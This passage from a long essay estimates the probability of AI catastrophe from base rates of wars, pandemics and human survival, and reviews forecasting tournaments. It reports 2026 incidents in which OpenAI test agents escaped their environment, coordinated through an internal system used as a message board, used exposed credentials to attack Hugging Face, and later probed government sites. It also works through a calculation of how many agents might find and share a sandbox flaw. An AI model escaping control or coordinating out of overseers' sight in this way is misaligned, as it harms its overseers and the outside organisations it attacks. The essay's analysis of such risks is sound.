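
A smaller exponent *a* means a heavier tail. Steinhardt's 1/*r* rule is a power law with an exponent of 1. Clauset's estimate for wars is about 0.53, so a war ten times as deadly is only about 3.4 times as rare. The median war in these data killed 7,900 soldiers, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many.

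Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for this wide range in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*. They studied how battle deaths changed from one year to the next in wars between 1946 and 2008. Fighting was about as likely to become ten times deadlier as ten times less deadly, and small changes were more common than large ones. Because these changes multiply, wars that start alike can have very different death tolls. Suppose a war lasts three years and kills 1,000 soldiers in the first. It kills 111,000 in total if annual deaths rise tenfold each year, 3,000 if they stay level, and 1,110 if they fall by 90% each year.

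When Clauset and colleagues removed escalation from their model, it no longer produced wars as large as the real ones. They found that civil wars tended to de-escalate once they became very large, but that wars between states carried a persistent risk of further escalation. The finding about wars between states is less certain, because only 18 of those in the data lasted more than a year.

A heavy tail also makes past averages misleading. If a hundred people each buy a lottery ticket and nobody wins the jackpot, their average winnings understate what a ticket is worth. Cirillo and Taleb corrected for this using data on 565 conflicts since the year 1, with death tolls adjusted to today's population. For conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths, the recorded average was about 18 million, but they estimated the true average at about 37 million because the record is too short to include enough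 of the largest wars.

### Has war become less deadly since 1945?

None of Steinhardt's 17 disasters began after 1945. At a rate of 11 in 523 years, the chance of a gap this long is about 19%, so it could easily be luck. But many scholars believe large wars really have become less likely, and call the period since the Second World War the "long peace".

Clauset tested this idea on wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths, the largest quarter of the 95 wars in his data. Nineteen of them began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and only five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He simulated many histories in which wars began on their real dates but their sizes were drawn at random from the historical record, so that the underlying risk never changed. About 62% of the simulations contained a stretch at least as long and peaceful as 1940 to 2003. About 11% contained one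 as violent as 1914 to 1939, when ten large wars began.

The 62% is the chance that a long peace would occur at some point in the 181 years. Someone who had a reason to expect peace after 1945, such as nuclear weapons, needs the chance for that period in particular. At the average rate for the whole record, we would expect about 8.5 large wars to have begun between 1940 and 2003, and the chance of five or fewer is roughly 15%. That is still weak evidence of a change, though stronger than the 62% suggests. But people proposed 1945 as a turning point partly because they had noticed the peace that followed, and starting the count just after the world wars makes the later period look more peaceful.

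Clauset estimates that the current pattern would have to last about another hundred years from 2003 to become statistically significant. Even with no large wars anywhere, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. The danger could therefore have fallen moderately without the change being detectable in data like these, although he thinks they rule out a dramatic fall. He also suggests that peace among the European powers may have coincided with more war in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, so that the global total hardly changed.

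Cirillo and Taleb reach a similar conclusion from waiting times. In their data, conflicts that killed at least five million people came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps typically differed from that average by more than 93 years, so sixty or seventy years without one is unremarkable. They found no trend in the frequency of large wars since 1500. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, concludes that a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically, but it relies only on these same studies.

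If Clauset is right that a war with a given number of deaths is as likely as ever, there is a 43% chance each century of one at least as deadly as the Second World War. The 16.6 million battle deaths of the Second World War were about 0.7% of the world's population in 1939, but the same number of battle deaths would be about 0.2% of today's eight billion people. The share matters when estimating whether a war could kill a tenth of humanity, or all of it, but Clauset objects to dividing deaths by population when looking for trends, because a larger population in Canada doesn't make a war in Yemen bloodier.

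### From a tenth of humanity to everyone

Steinhardt applies his rule only to disasters that kill up to 10% of humanity. If it held up to 100%, disasters that killed everyone would have a rate of 0.0002 a year, or about 2% a century. The worst disaster on his list killed about a quarter of humanity, so this extends the curve by a factor of less than four, but it doesn't account for how hard it is to kill the last survivors, who may live on remote islands or have immunity.

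The political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a power law to war deaths in his book *Only the Dead*. His curve implies that one war in 200 would be at least twice as deadly as the Second World War, and that 3 in 10,000 would kill at least eight billion people. The death toll rises about 240-fold between those two thresholds, while the probability falls only 17-fold. If a new war begins about every 1.9 years, as in Clauset's data, the chance of one that kills eight billion is about 1.6% a century. But a power law has no upper limit, so the curve also gives a positive probability to a war that kills 80 billion people. At some point it must stop describing real wars.

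Vasco Grilo, in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024), argues that the risk is far lower. He used records of conflict deaths from 1400 to 2000 and fitted 111 kinds of curve to the worst tenth of the years. The median curve gave no chance of extinction, but one curve in twenty gave a chance of about 5% a year or more. At 5% a year, humanity would have had a 1 in 28 trillion chance of surviving those six centuries, so Grilo reasonably concluded that such curves were useless.

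He put more trust in power laws fitted to smaller and smaller groups of the worst years. When he used nearly half of the years, the risk of extinction was about 0.012% a year, close to the figure implied by Braumoeller's curve. When he used only the worst 32 years, it fell to about 9 in a trillion. Both choices are defensible, but their results differ by a factor of about 14 million.

Grilo prefers the lower figure because the worst years are the most relevant to extinction, and because deaths can't exceed the number of people, so the curve has to bend downwards eventually. But the 32 years are weaker evidence than they appear. Records from 1400 capture only a small part of the deaths, so he scaled up the older figures using estimates by Peter Brecke, who compiled the data and called his estimates little better than a wild guess. This correction changed the worst years from those of the two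 world wars to those of the Thirty Years' War (1618 to 1648). Many of the 32 years therefore probably belong to one war and aren't independent observations.

As another objection, a reader of Grilo's work suggested applying his method to deaths from asteroids over the past 200 years. It would give a vanishingly small chance that an asteroid kills a billion people, even though we know from craters and telescopes that large asteroids exist. A record of deaths is a poor guide when the worst events would come from a process that did not operate during the period it covers. Nuclear war between two countries with large arsenals may be an example.

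Another objection is to Grilo's use of the median. Suppose a forecaster thinks ten curves are equally plausible, and nine give no risk of extinction while the tenth gives 0.1% a year. The median is zero, but she should use the arithmetic mean, 0.01%, as with reference classes. Grilo answered that using the mean ignores the information in very low estimates. That would be a good reason to trust the tenth curve less, but the mean would fall to a few in a trillion only if she were almost certain that the tenth curve was wrong.

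Clauset notes that uncertainty is greatest at the far end of the curve, where there are the fewest wars to check it against. We can use the historical record to estimate roughly how often a disaster kills 1% of humanity. It provides much less evidence about 10%, and an estimate for 100% depends almost entirely on the choice of curve.

### What humanity's survival can tell us

There is another way to estimate the risk of extinction, which is to ask how high it could have been, given that humanity is still here. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this method for natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Fossils show that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of extinction is *μ* each year, the probability of surviving *t* years is

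*e*^(−*μt*).

If the annual risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 200,000 years, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. A risk of 1 in 87,000 would have given humanity a 10% chance, so the true risk is probably lower than that too. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the second limit to 1 in 870,000.

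The obvious objection is that researchers could only have found that humanity survived, because if it had died out, there would be no scientists to study the record. This bias is called an observation selection effect. Similarly, a researcher who interviewed old soldiers about their battles would find that all of them had survived, however dangerous the battles were.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept the objection but show that it is usually less serious than it sounds. If a species had a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying out each year and would normally take a million years to develop science, it would almost certainly die out first. The few such species that succeeded would typically do so after only about 1,000 years, so their scientists would find a short history behind them. Our scientists find a history of at least 200,000 years, which would be very surprising if our risk were that high.

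In their simplest model of how scientific observers arise, the selection effect less than doubles the limits, however slowly observers normally appear. The bias becomes severe only if science takes nearly 200,000 years to develop and almost never develops sooner. They consider this implausible, partly because some African communities were making art and advanced tools over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

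Selection effects should matter even less for Steinhardt's count. The Black Death left about three quarters of humanity alive, so many people could record it. The bias grows as a disaster gets closer to killing everyone, and it is complete for extinction because nobody would survive to record it.

The extended 1/*r* rule gives a rate of 0.0002 a year, or 1 in 5,000, which is nearly three times the highest rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allow for natural dangers. At 1 in 5,000 a year, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would have been about 4 in a billion billion. So if 2% a century is right today, the danger must have grown enormously in recent times. That is possible, because hunter-gatherers had no nuclear weapons and no aircraft to spread diseases. But anyone who believes it needs an argument about modern weapons and travel, because the 2% figure can't be derived from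 old wars and plagues alone.

For the same reason, the limits don't apply to dangers that people have only recently created. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for about 81 years. Applying the same method to that period raises the limit from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 35, so our survival so far is compatible with a very high risk. AI more capable than people doesn't exist yet, so we have no record of surviving it.

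Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that human-made dangers are probably greater than natural ones, but admit that this is more speculative. They take Kennedy's estimate of a one-in-three chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war, and suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity. On those assumptions, the risk of extinction in 1962 was more than four times their highest limit for natural dangers. The calculation combines a remembered estimate with an assumed one, and 1962 was an exceptional year. But it shows that even a small chance of extinction per war could make the risk from nuclear war greater than the risk from all natural dangers combined.

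### Steinhardt's step from past disasters to AI

Steinhardt looks for properties that AI shares with past causes of catastrophe. He doesn't think being a new technology is enough to give AI a high probability of causing one, because people have invented many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe by his definition. Besides large natural events, he finds two main groups of causes, both of which can start small and reach the whole world: self-replicating organisms that their victims have not adapted to, such as new diseases, and coordinated groups of people seeking land, resources or power.

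He argues that AI has something in common with each group. It can copy itself and adapt quickly to new data. Developers could probably also train AI systems to cooperate in groups far larger than the 150 or so people humans evolved to live among. He expects AI to raise the chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity in the next 25 years from 5% to 15%.

The 5% comes from Steinhardt's historical count, but the 10% for AI is a personal judgement, which he planned to defend in a separate essay. Most of his total is therefore not based on history, and AI's share rises to four fifths if we replace the 5% with the 2.5% from the direct count. The two parts may also overlap, since Steinhardt says that counting AI's help in making engineered diseases is arguably counting the same danger twice.

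The argument from shared properties also has a gap. Steinhardt began with disasters and asked what their causes had in common, but a forecaster needs to know how often things with those properties cause disasters. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 new diseases have reached humans since 1500. Three appear on his list, so a new disease would have had a 0.3% chance of killing 1% of humanity. Most self-replicators would then be harmless on that scale, even though self-replication would be common among the causes of disaster. Similarly, some coordinated groups, such as armies, have caused disasters, but most, such as orchestras and supermarkets, have not.

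Steinhardt partly fills this gap by asking why most predators and diseases don't wipe out their victims. When prey becomes scarce, a predator that eats nothing else starves, and a disease that kills too many of its hosts has nobody left to infect. Extinction is more likely when the attacker is new to its victims and can survive without them. These conditions are more useful than self-replication alone, because a forecaster can check whether AI meets them. AI is new to us, but at present it depends on people for chips and electricity. A system that killed most of humanity would soon lose both, unless machines could already supply them.

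## Where AI resembles a war or a pandemic and where it does not

Steinhardt looked for properties that AI shares with plagues and conquering armies. AI also differs from them in many ways, and a forecaster who uses their death tolls needs to know how each difference affects her estimate. Some differences make an AI catastrophe more likely than the historical rate suggests, some make it less likely, and others only widen the range of reasonable estimates.

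### When a likeness counts as evidence

A forum post called *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* describes how an argument by analogy works. Cigarettes can do more harm than good, and governments regulate them. AI might also do more harm than good, so governments should regulate it too. The conclusion follows only if AI resembles cigarettes in the ways that make regulating them sensible. AI can differ from cigarettes in other ways, such as not being smoked, without weakening the argument.

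In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Barnett (2024) argues that many comparisons establish almost nothing about how real AI systems will behave, although they leave listeners with a vivid picture of such systems. His examples include Geoffrey Hinton's remark that AI taking over would be like a nuclear war, because everyone loses, and Joe Carlsmith's comparison of AI to an engineered virus that gets harder to contain once it is out.

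Barnett also thinks people choose analogies for the feeling they produce. The researcher Ajeya Cotra compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear off your face as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. He accepts that the chimpanzee shows a carefully raised creature could turn on its owner, but he sees no reason to think it shows that AI probably will.

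Barnett makes an exception for people who collect every relevant example, including the inconvenient ones, and work out a base rate. One reader replied that a reference class may itself be an analogy, but a more systematic one that leaves less room for choosing convenient examples. The reader recommended trying a range of classes and weights, as Freitas-Groff did. Another reader thought that analogies and reference classes differ only in degree, and that a reference class is better the less controversial it is. By that standard, past wars are a good reference class for the next war but only an analogy for AI, because their relevance to AI is disputed.

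Barnett wants people to use detailed arguments about AI itself. But he expects AI systems to be "born directly into our society", and a critic pointed out that this wording makes readers think of children. Barnett answered that he had labelled the passage as a picture, not an argument. It is probably impossible to think about something unprecedented without comparing it to anything. A more practical suggestion from the same discussion was to give two plausible analogies and explain where AI falls between them.

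People can also dismiss comparisons too easily. One forum writer complains that pessimists answer every reassuring precedent by imagining a future AI so powerful that the precedent no longer applies. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that there is no standard argument for doom to respond to. A reader objected that the three of them would accept only empirical evidence. Someone who says "AI is different" can avoid much of this quarrel by naming the difference and saying whether it raises or lowers the estimated probability of disaster.

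### Seven features compared

The table's last column gives the effect on an estimate carried over from wars and pandemics, such as the rate of 0.1% to 0.2% a year for disasters that kill a tenth of humanity.

| Feature | War | Pandemic | AI catastrophe | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Graded, often ending in a settlement | Graded by the number of deaths | Disputed | Less certain |
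| Past cases | 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 | Five that killed at least 1% of humanity within ten years | None | Less certain |
| Tested theory | None that predicts the course | Works for a few weeks ahead | None | Less certain |
| Adapting opponent | Yes, and it plans | Mutates but can't plan | Possibly, and it might plan | Up if AI has goals that conflict with ours, down if not |
| Warning and correction | Often weeks of crisis, but hard to stop once fighting starts | Case counts, and policies can change every week | Some small failures so far | Down if small failures come first and people fix the cause, up if not |
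| Who decides | A few leaders | Officials and millions of other people | A few companies and governments | Less certain |
| Recovery | Usual | Usual | Impossible after extinction or a permanent loss of control | Up for permanent disaster |

The lack of past cases and of a tested theory justifies a wider range of estimates, not a higher or lower one. But people may treat unfamiliarity as danger. A forum user, bgarfinkel, noticed that people who study existential risks worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse, and that 10% can be a reasonable first reaction to a new danger. If further research would settle the matter completely, someone at 10% should expect a 90% chance that it will reassure her. The 10% already includes that chance, so it is no reason to lower her estimate in advance, but she should expect the estimate to change a lot.

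*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's CSET, proposes giving two figures, belief and plausibility, when data and theory are this thin. Belief is how much the evidence supports a claim, and plausibility is how far the evidence leaves the claim open. The assessor who put humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years between 30% and 90% could give survival a belief of 30% and a plausibility of 90%.

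An opponent that adapts makes safeguards less reliable. A virus can evolve to evade a vaccine, but it can't learn that a vaccine is coming and prepare for it, as an enemy general could. An AI might be able to plan like the general and copy itself like the virus. Suppose a test environment has a flaw that any single AI agent has a 0.1% chance of finding. If 1,200 agents search independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

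1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%.

If the agents can't communicate, only about one will get out on average. If they can, the first to find the flaw can tell all the others.

However, a war has an opponent by definition, and AI may never become one. Developers choose how to train an AI system and can test or delete it, while a general has no such control over an enemy army. A forecaster who expects this control to keep AI cooperative should estimate a probability below the base rate for wars, at least for disasters in which AI acts on its own.

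Outcomes are also harder to forecast when they depend on fewer people's decisions. If 1,000 households each have a 60% chance of staying at home during an epidemic, and they choose independently, the share that stays at home will almost certainly be between 55% and 65%. If three leaders each have a 60% chance of holding back, and all three must do so to prevent a disaster, they succeed only 22% of the time. If each leader's chance is really 70%, that figure rises to 34%, so a modest misjudgement about a few people changes the forecast considerably. AI seems closer to 1914 than to an epidemic in this respect. In an essay, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer claims that a few hundred researchers at a handful of companies are shaping the future.

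The difference in recovery is partly a matter of definition, since p(doom) counts only permanent disasters, but the causes also differ. The survivors of the Black Death could rebuild because the plague receded, whereas an AI that had taken control could keep preventing people from rebuilding. Extending Steinhardt's 1/*r* rule further than he would implies that one in ten of the disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity would kill everyone. Someone who expects a hostile AI to pursue the survivors should use a higher share.

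### The doomcoin dispute

After the original comparison with a war and a coronavirus, another commenter objected to the "doomcoin", the commenter's term for how people think about p(doom). The commenter thought they imagine a coin about to be tossed and argue about the chance of heads. The commenter first described victory in war as more or less binary, but then pointed out that the terms of a peace agreement can affect citizens' lives in many ways. A pandemic is also a matter of degree, since it might destroy 90% of economic activity in one country and 10% in another. The commenter thought AI was even less like a coin toss, because many different values could shape the future, in more or less detail, and nobody arguing about heads or tails will think about which ones.

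The defender of p(doom) who had made the comparison replied that the outcomes of war vary more by degree than those of AI. A war can end in anything from annihilation to total victory, and most wars probably end in some sort of negotiated settlement. For AI, the defender put most of the probability on total victory by systems whose goals are far from ours. The defender gave a smaller share to systems whose goals nearly match ours, which could turn out noticeably better or noticeably worse than extinction, and the rest to human victory, which the defender agreed could take several forms.

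An invented example shows why this matters for p(doom). One forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that AI kills everyone and a 5% chance of a smaller disaster whose death toll is equally likely to be any share of humanity. Another thinks there is a 60% chance of a disaster whose death toll is equally likely to be anything from nobody to everyone.

| "Doom" means that AI kills at least | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
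|---|---|---|
| 10% of humanity | 29.5% | 54% |
| 50% of humanity | 27.5% | 30% |
| 90% of humanity | 25.5% | 6% |

The first forecaster's p(doom) hardly changes with the definition, so the coin describes her beliefs well, whereas the second forecaster's p(doom) varies ninefold. Asking people for probabilities at several thresholds would therefore show which forecaster they resemble, but not which forecaster is right.

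To find out who is right, we would need evidence about whether AI systems will have to bargain. Countries often settle because each can still hurt the other. If one AI system, or a group acting together, could get so far ahead that people had nothing to threaten it with or offer it, settlements would be rare and the defender's groups would look sensible. If many systems of similar strength worked for different owners, we should expect more outcomes in between. It would also help to know whether an AI whose goals are slightly wrong tends to stay that way or drift further from what people want.

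The defender's groups also leave out some disasters. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the main danger is the power superintelligence will give people, including easier ways to make dangerous technologies, rather than an AI escaping control. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus that killed a fifth of humanity, neither AI nor humanity would have won. A forecaster who takes this route to disaster seriously should expect more graded outcomes than the defender does.

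The defender expected anyone who thought seriously about the possibilities to sort them into the same few groups. But neither side offered evidence about how AI outcomes are distributed, and people who have thought hard about AI still disagree. The defender also argued that p(doom) would be worth discussing even if AI outcomes were more graded than those of wars. That seems right, because forecasters can give a probability for each of several thresholds. The doomcoin objection is therefore a good reason to ask for more than one probability.

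Another forum member proposed replacing the number with two plus or minus signs, one for whether we have a long time before dangerous AI arrives and one for whether making it safe is easy. "Doom−−" would mean little time and a hard problem. The signs show why someone is worried, which a bare 97% doesn't. But two people who both answer "doom−−" could put the chance of extinction at 30% and 99%, and they might want very different policies.

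### The comparison with February 2020

In February 2026 Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, published *Something big is happening in AI*, a warning that people have read over 70 million times, by one count. Shumer (2026) asks readers to remember February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed odd. He thinks we are in the "this seems overblown" phase of something "much, much bigger than Covid". He writes mainly about jobs, but people could make the same comparison for catastrophe.

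In *Something big is happening in AI*, a reply that reuses his headline, Chilson and Frazier (2026) agree that AI can do long and complex tasks very quickly, but they call his tone and other conclusions irresponsible.

The comparison is weakest on measurement. In early 2020 epidemiologists could count cases and deaths, and by March the Imperial team could assume that about 0.9% of infected people would die. If 1,000 people were infected and infections doubled five times, there would be 32,000 infections and eventually about 290 deaths. The counts were far from perfect, but people could also judge the danger by how full hospitals were. On his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander discussed Japan, where reported cases rose only from 200 to 1,300 in a month. He concluded that Japan was testing very few people, but he also noticed that its hospitals weren't overflowing as Italy's were,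 which suggested that it really did have few infections.

Researchers measure AI capability too, for example by testing how well a system writes software. Shumer's evidence is that he can describe an app, leave his computer for four hours and come back to find it finished. But nobody has an equivalent of the 0.9%. If AI systems become able to handle tasks 32 times as long, they might do 32 times as much harm, hardly any more, or a kind of harm that was impossible before. Growth in capability is a reason to expect large changes soon, but forecasters can't work out from it how many people will die.

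It can even be hard to tell whether AI caused a particular harm. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* describes outages in November 2026 at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and other organizations. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, repeated a contact's suspicion that superintelligence was responsible. Investigators and the companies found a network-capacity problem, a software bug and trouble with a router installation. A doctor who suspects COVID-19 can test the patient for the virus, but there was no similar test for the suspicion Mullin repeated.

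In *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, Pavón objects that COVID-19 was "indifferent to human institutions", while AI has to pass through markets, regulations and slow purchasing departments. This exaggerates the difference, because people's choices also slowed the virus. The objection works fairly well for jobs, since an AI can't replace a firm's accountants until the firm buys it. It works less well for AI that escapes control, which could do harm before anyone sells it.

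Shumer also chose an outbreak that became a pandemic. In early 2003 people were talking about SARS, another virus overseas, but health officials stopped it that summer after about 8,000 cases. Someone who remembered only February 2020 would overestimate how often such warnings come true.

### Warnings and responses in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the models instead hacked the infrastructure around the test, escaped the test environment, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Observers told Booth it was the first real case of AI escaping human control in the way researchers had long feared.

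*OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) summarises a technical report that OpenAI published in August. According to the summary, the agents had turned an internal software-management system into a message board, where they coordinated without human direction. They found Hugging Face credentials left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* puts the number of agents at about 1,200, of which about 700 joined the attack.

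Warning of the attack came late. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended. CBS News reports that similar activity had been going on since May but became known only later. European leaders in 1914, by contrast, knew about the crisis from the start and had 37 days between the assassination and Britain's declaration of war. The immediate harm from the attack was limited, though Booth points out that it could have been much worse in a hospital or a power grid.

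*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had responded by pausing its frontier training and moving resources to safety. The company paused again in September, which KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* described as the second pause in three months. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) gives a different trigger from the one in KQED's headline, saying that experimental models had used a flaw in the internet's address system to reach outside services. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, with the models offline.

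The pauses are evidence against the most fatalistic view, that no company would ever stop. But OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and restart, and the changes it made in August didn't prevent the trouble in September. An 11-day pause at one company is also weak evidence about whether governments could hold back every company for years.

The incidents also don't give a probability of catastrophe, partly because it is unclear how to count them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California has sued OpenAI and describes the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If there has been one incident and no catastrophe, the formula that Freitas-Groff used for inventions gives the next incident a 0.5 ÷ 2, or 25%, chance of becoming a catastrophe. If there have been 80, it gives 0.5 ÷ 81, or about 0.6%. The lawyers' broader definition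 of an incident lowers the estimate fortyfold, although AI is no safer.

People also disagree about what the July attack revealed. Higgins (2026) argues in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI hadn't restricted the agents properly and that they followed a logical path to an outside server. He also argues that frightened commentators had accepted the AI industry's story about how powerful its products are. He may be right that better restrictions would have stopped the agents. But many researchers worry about exactly this kind of behavior, in which agents follow a logical path to somewhere nobody wanted them to go.

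Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that advanced AI is very hard to control. She believes an incident like July's was 90% likely this year if AI is that hard to control and 60% likely if it isn't, because careless testing could cause one in either case. The incident should raise her 20% only to about 27%. She might also think the incident made governments more likely to act. In the earlier example, raising the chance of strong action from 40% to 50% cut the risk of disaster from 32% to 27.5%. The same incident can therefore lower her estimate of the risk of disaster even though it raises her estimate that AI is very hard to control.

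A hacked company is also far from a global catastrophe. IBTimes UK quotes Dario Amodei's warning that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet, and reports his estimate that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. That would be an enormous disaster, but it would be far from killing a tenth of humanity. A forecaster who thinks one would lead to the other has to explain how, because the July attack doesn't show the steps between them.

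Investigators could learn more by finding out what would have stopped the agents if Hugging Face hadn't noticed them, much as historians ask who else would have checked the false alarm after Petrov. METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that examined the attack, had only six days and limited records, according to CBS News. OpenAI has since promised METR and three other evaluators much deeper access, including to its training data and monitoring systems. If the evaluators also publish how many tests ran without trouble, forecasters will at least be able to calculate how often such escapes happen.

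## How well forecasters have done on rare and unprecedented events

Until such counts exist for AI, any probability of catastrophe depends heavily on judgement. Researchers have often tested how well people forecast events over the next few months, but they have much less evidence about how well people forecast rare disasters.

### Training in base rates

In 2016 Welton Chang and colleagues reported that the training Tetlock's team gave its volunteers in the intelligence-agency tournament took less than an hour and improved their accuracy by 6 to 11%, as measured by the Brier score. A volunteer who would have averaged 0.20 without the training would average about 0.18 or 0.19 with it. That is a worthwhile improvement for an hour's work, but too small to make a poor forecaster excellent.

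Christopher Karvetski and colleagues later used software to analyse the explanations that forecasters wrote. The best forecasters mentioned comparison classes more often and did more to weigh conflicting arguments. This is a correlation, so these habits may reflect skill rather than cause it. Most of the questions closed within a year and concerned events such as elections and ceasefires, which have plenty of precedents.

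### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast much larger and more distant events. About half were superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. The rest were experts. Participants first made forecasts alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The Institute gave prizes for good explanations.

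Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked yet, so the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring, a method that *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) discusses. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. They scored better the closer those predictions were to the groups' actual forecasts. Someone who put the risk of extinction by AI at 10%, but guessed that the superforecasters would say 0.5% and the AI experts 4%, would have done well, since the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The hope is that people who understand how careful forecasters reason about a risk will also judge it well themselves. But participants can all score well even if they all make the same mistake about the risk.

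Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives these median forecasts for 2100.

| Cause | Group | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | Fewer than 5,000 people survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% |
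| Any cause | Superforecasters | 9.05% | 1% |

(The Institute asked about pathogens in a separate survey afterwards, because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information.)

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing the last column by the one before it gives a rough chance that a catastrophe of each kind would kill nearly everyone. For the superforecasters, this is 18% for AI, 2% for nuclear weapons and 0.2% for natural pathogens. So although they were sceptical about AI, they didn't expect an AI catastrophe to resemble a war or pandemic.

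The superforecasters' 9.05% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 is about 0.12% a year, within the range of 0.1% to 0.2% from the historical counts. The comparison is less exact because the tournament required the deaths to occur within five years. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* doubts that anything in recorded history would qualify, because it spreads the deaths from the Black Death over a few decades. On Steinhardt's dates, 1346 to 1353, the plague probably does qualify. One such event in 2,023 years gives a chance of about 3.8% by 2100, so by this stricter count the superforecasters expected the rest of the century to be more than twice as dangerous as the past.

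Participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates. In the top fifth, the median chance of extinction by AI was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among experts. This would be a good reason to worry less if reciprocal scores predicted accuracy over decades, but nobody knows whether they do. The 0.24% also comes from only five people. Superforecasters outscored experts only at predicting other superforecasters, perhaps because they are a small community and often discuss forecasts with each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. That mistake lowers a person's reciprocal score whether or not the worry is justified.

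The choice of participants may explain part of the gap between the groups. One reader of Hadshar's post noted that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The background material also listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of them exactly 5%, which could have pulled people's answers towards that figure. Using the median doesn't correct for a number that everyone read beforehand, though it does protect a group's estimate from a few careless answers. Some participants complained about such answers, including a forecast that fewer than 100 more people would ever live. The same reader noted that the median estimate in a public survey fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the Institute presented the question differently.

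The groups agreed much more about priorities. When the Institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters may have thought AI was a smaller danger than nuclear war but a more neglected one.

### Which comparisons the participants used

Each team summarized its members' arguments. On pandemics, the teams reasoned much as Steinhardt had. They usually put the annual chance of a pathogen killing over 1% of humanity within five years at 0.1% to 0.5%. The most common figures, 0.3% to 0.35%, imply a 20 to 24% chance by 2100. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that forecasters disagreed about which period to count, a choice that can change the rate considerably. Steinhardt's list contains three epidemics of roughly this size since 1500, or 0.57% a year, and five in the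 whole record, or 0.25% a year. Most forecasters then lowered the rate for natural pathogens because of modern medicine.

The forecasters had no comparable rate for AI. Those with low estimates often pointed out that people had wrongly predicted the approach of human-level AI before. One team argued that an AI at war with humanity would have no more reason to hunt down remote tribes in Papua New Guinea than to exterminate raccoons. Those with high estimates relied more on trends, such as the growth of computing power, and on how often recent systems had surprised researchers. These arguments come from summaries of whole teams, so they show how the reasoning behind high and low estimates differed, which is not quite the same as how experts and superforecasters differed.

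In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which it summarises in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. It recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts who were concerned about AI. The sceptics tended to start from the view that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived, the comparison to which Freitas-Groff gave the most weight. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

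### Why so few people changed their minds

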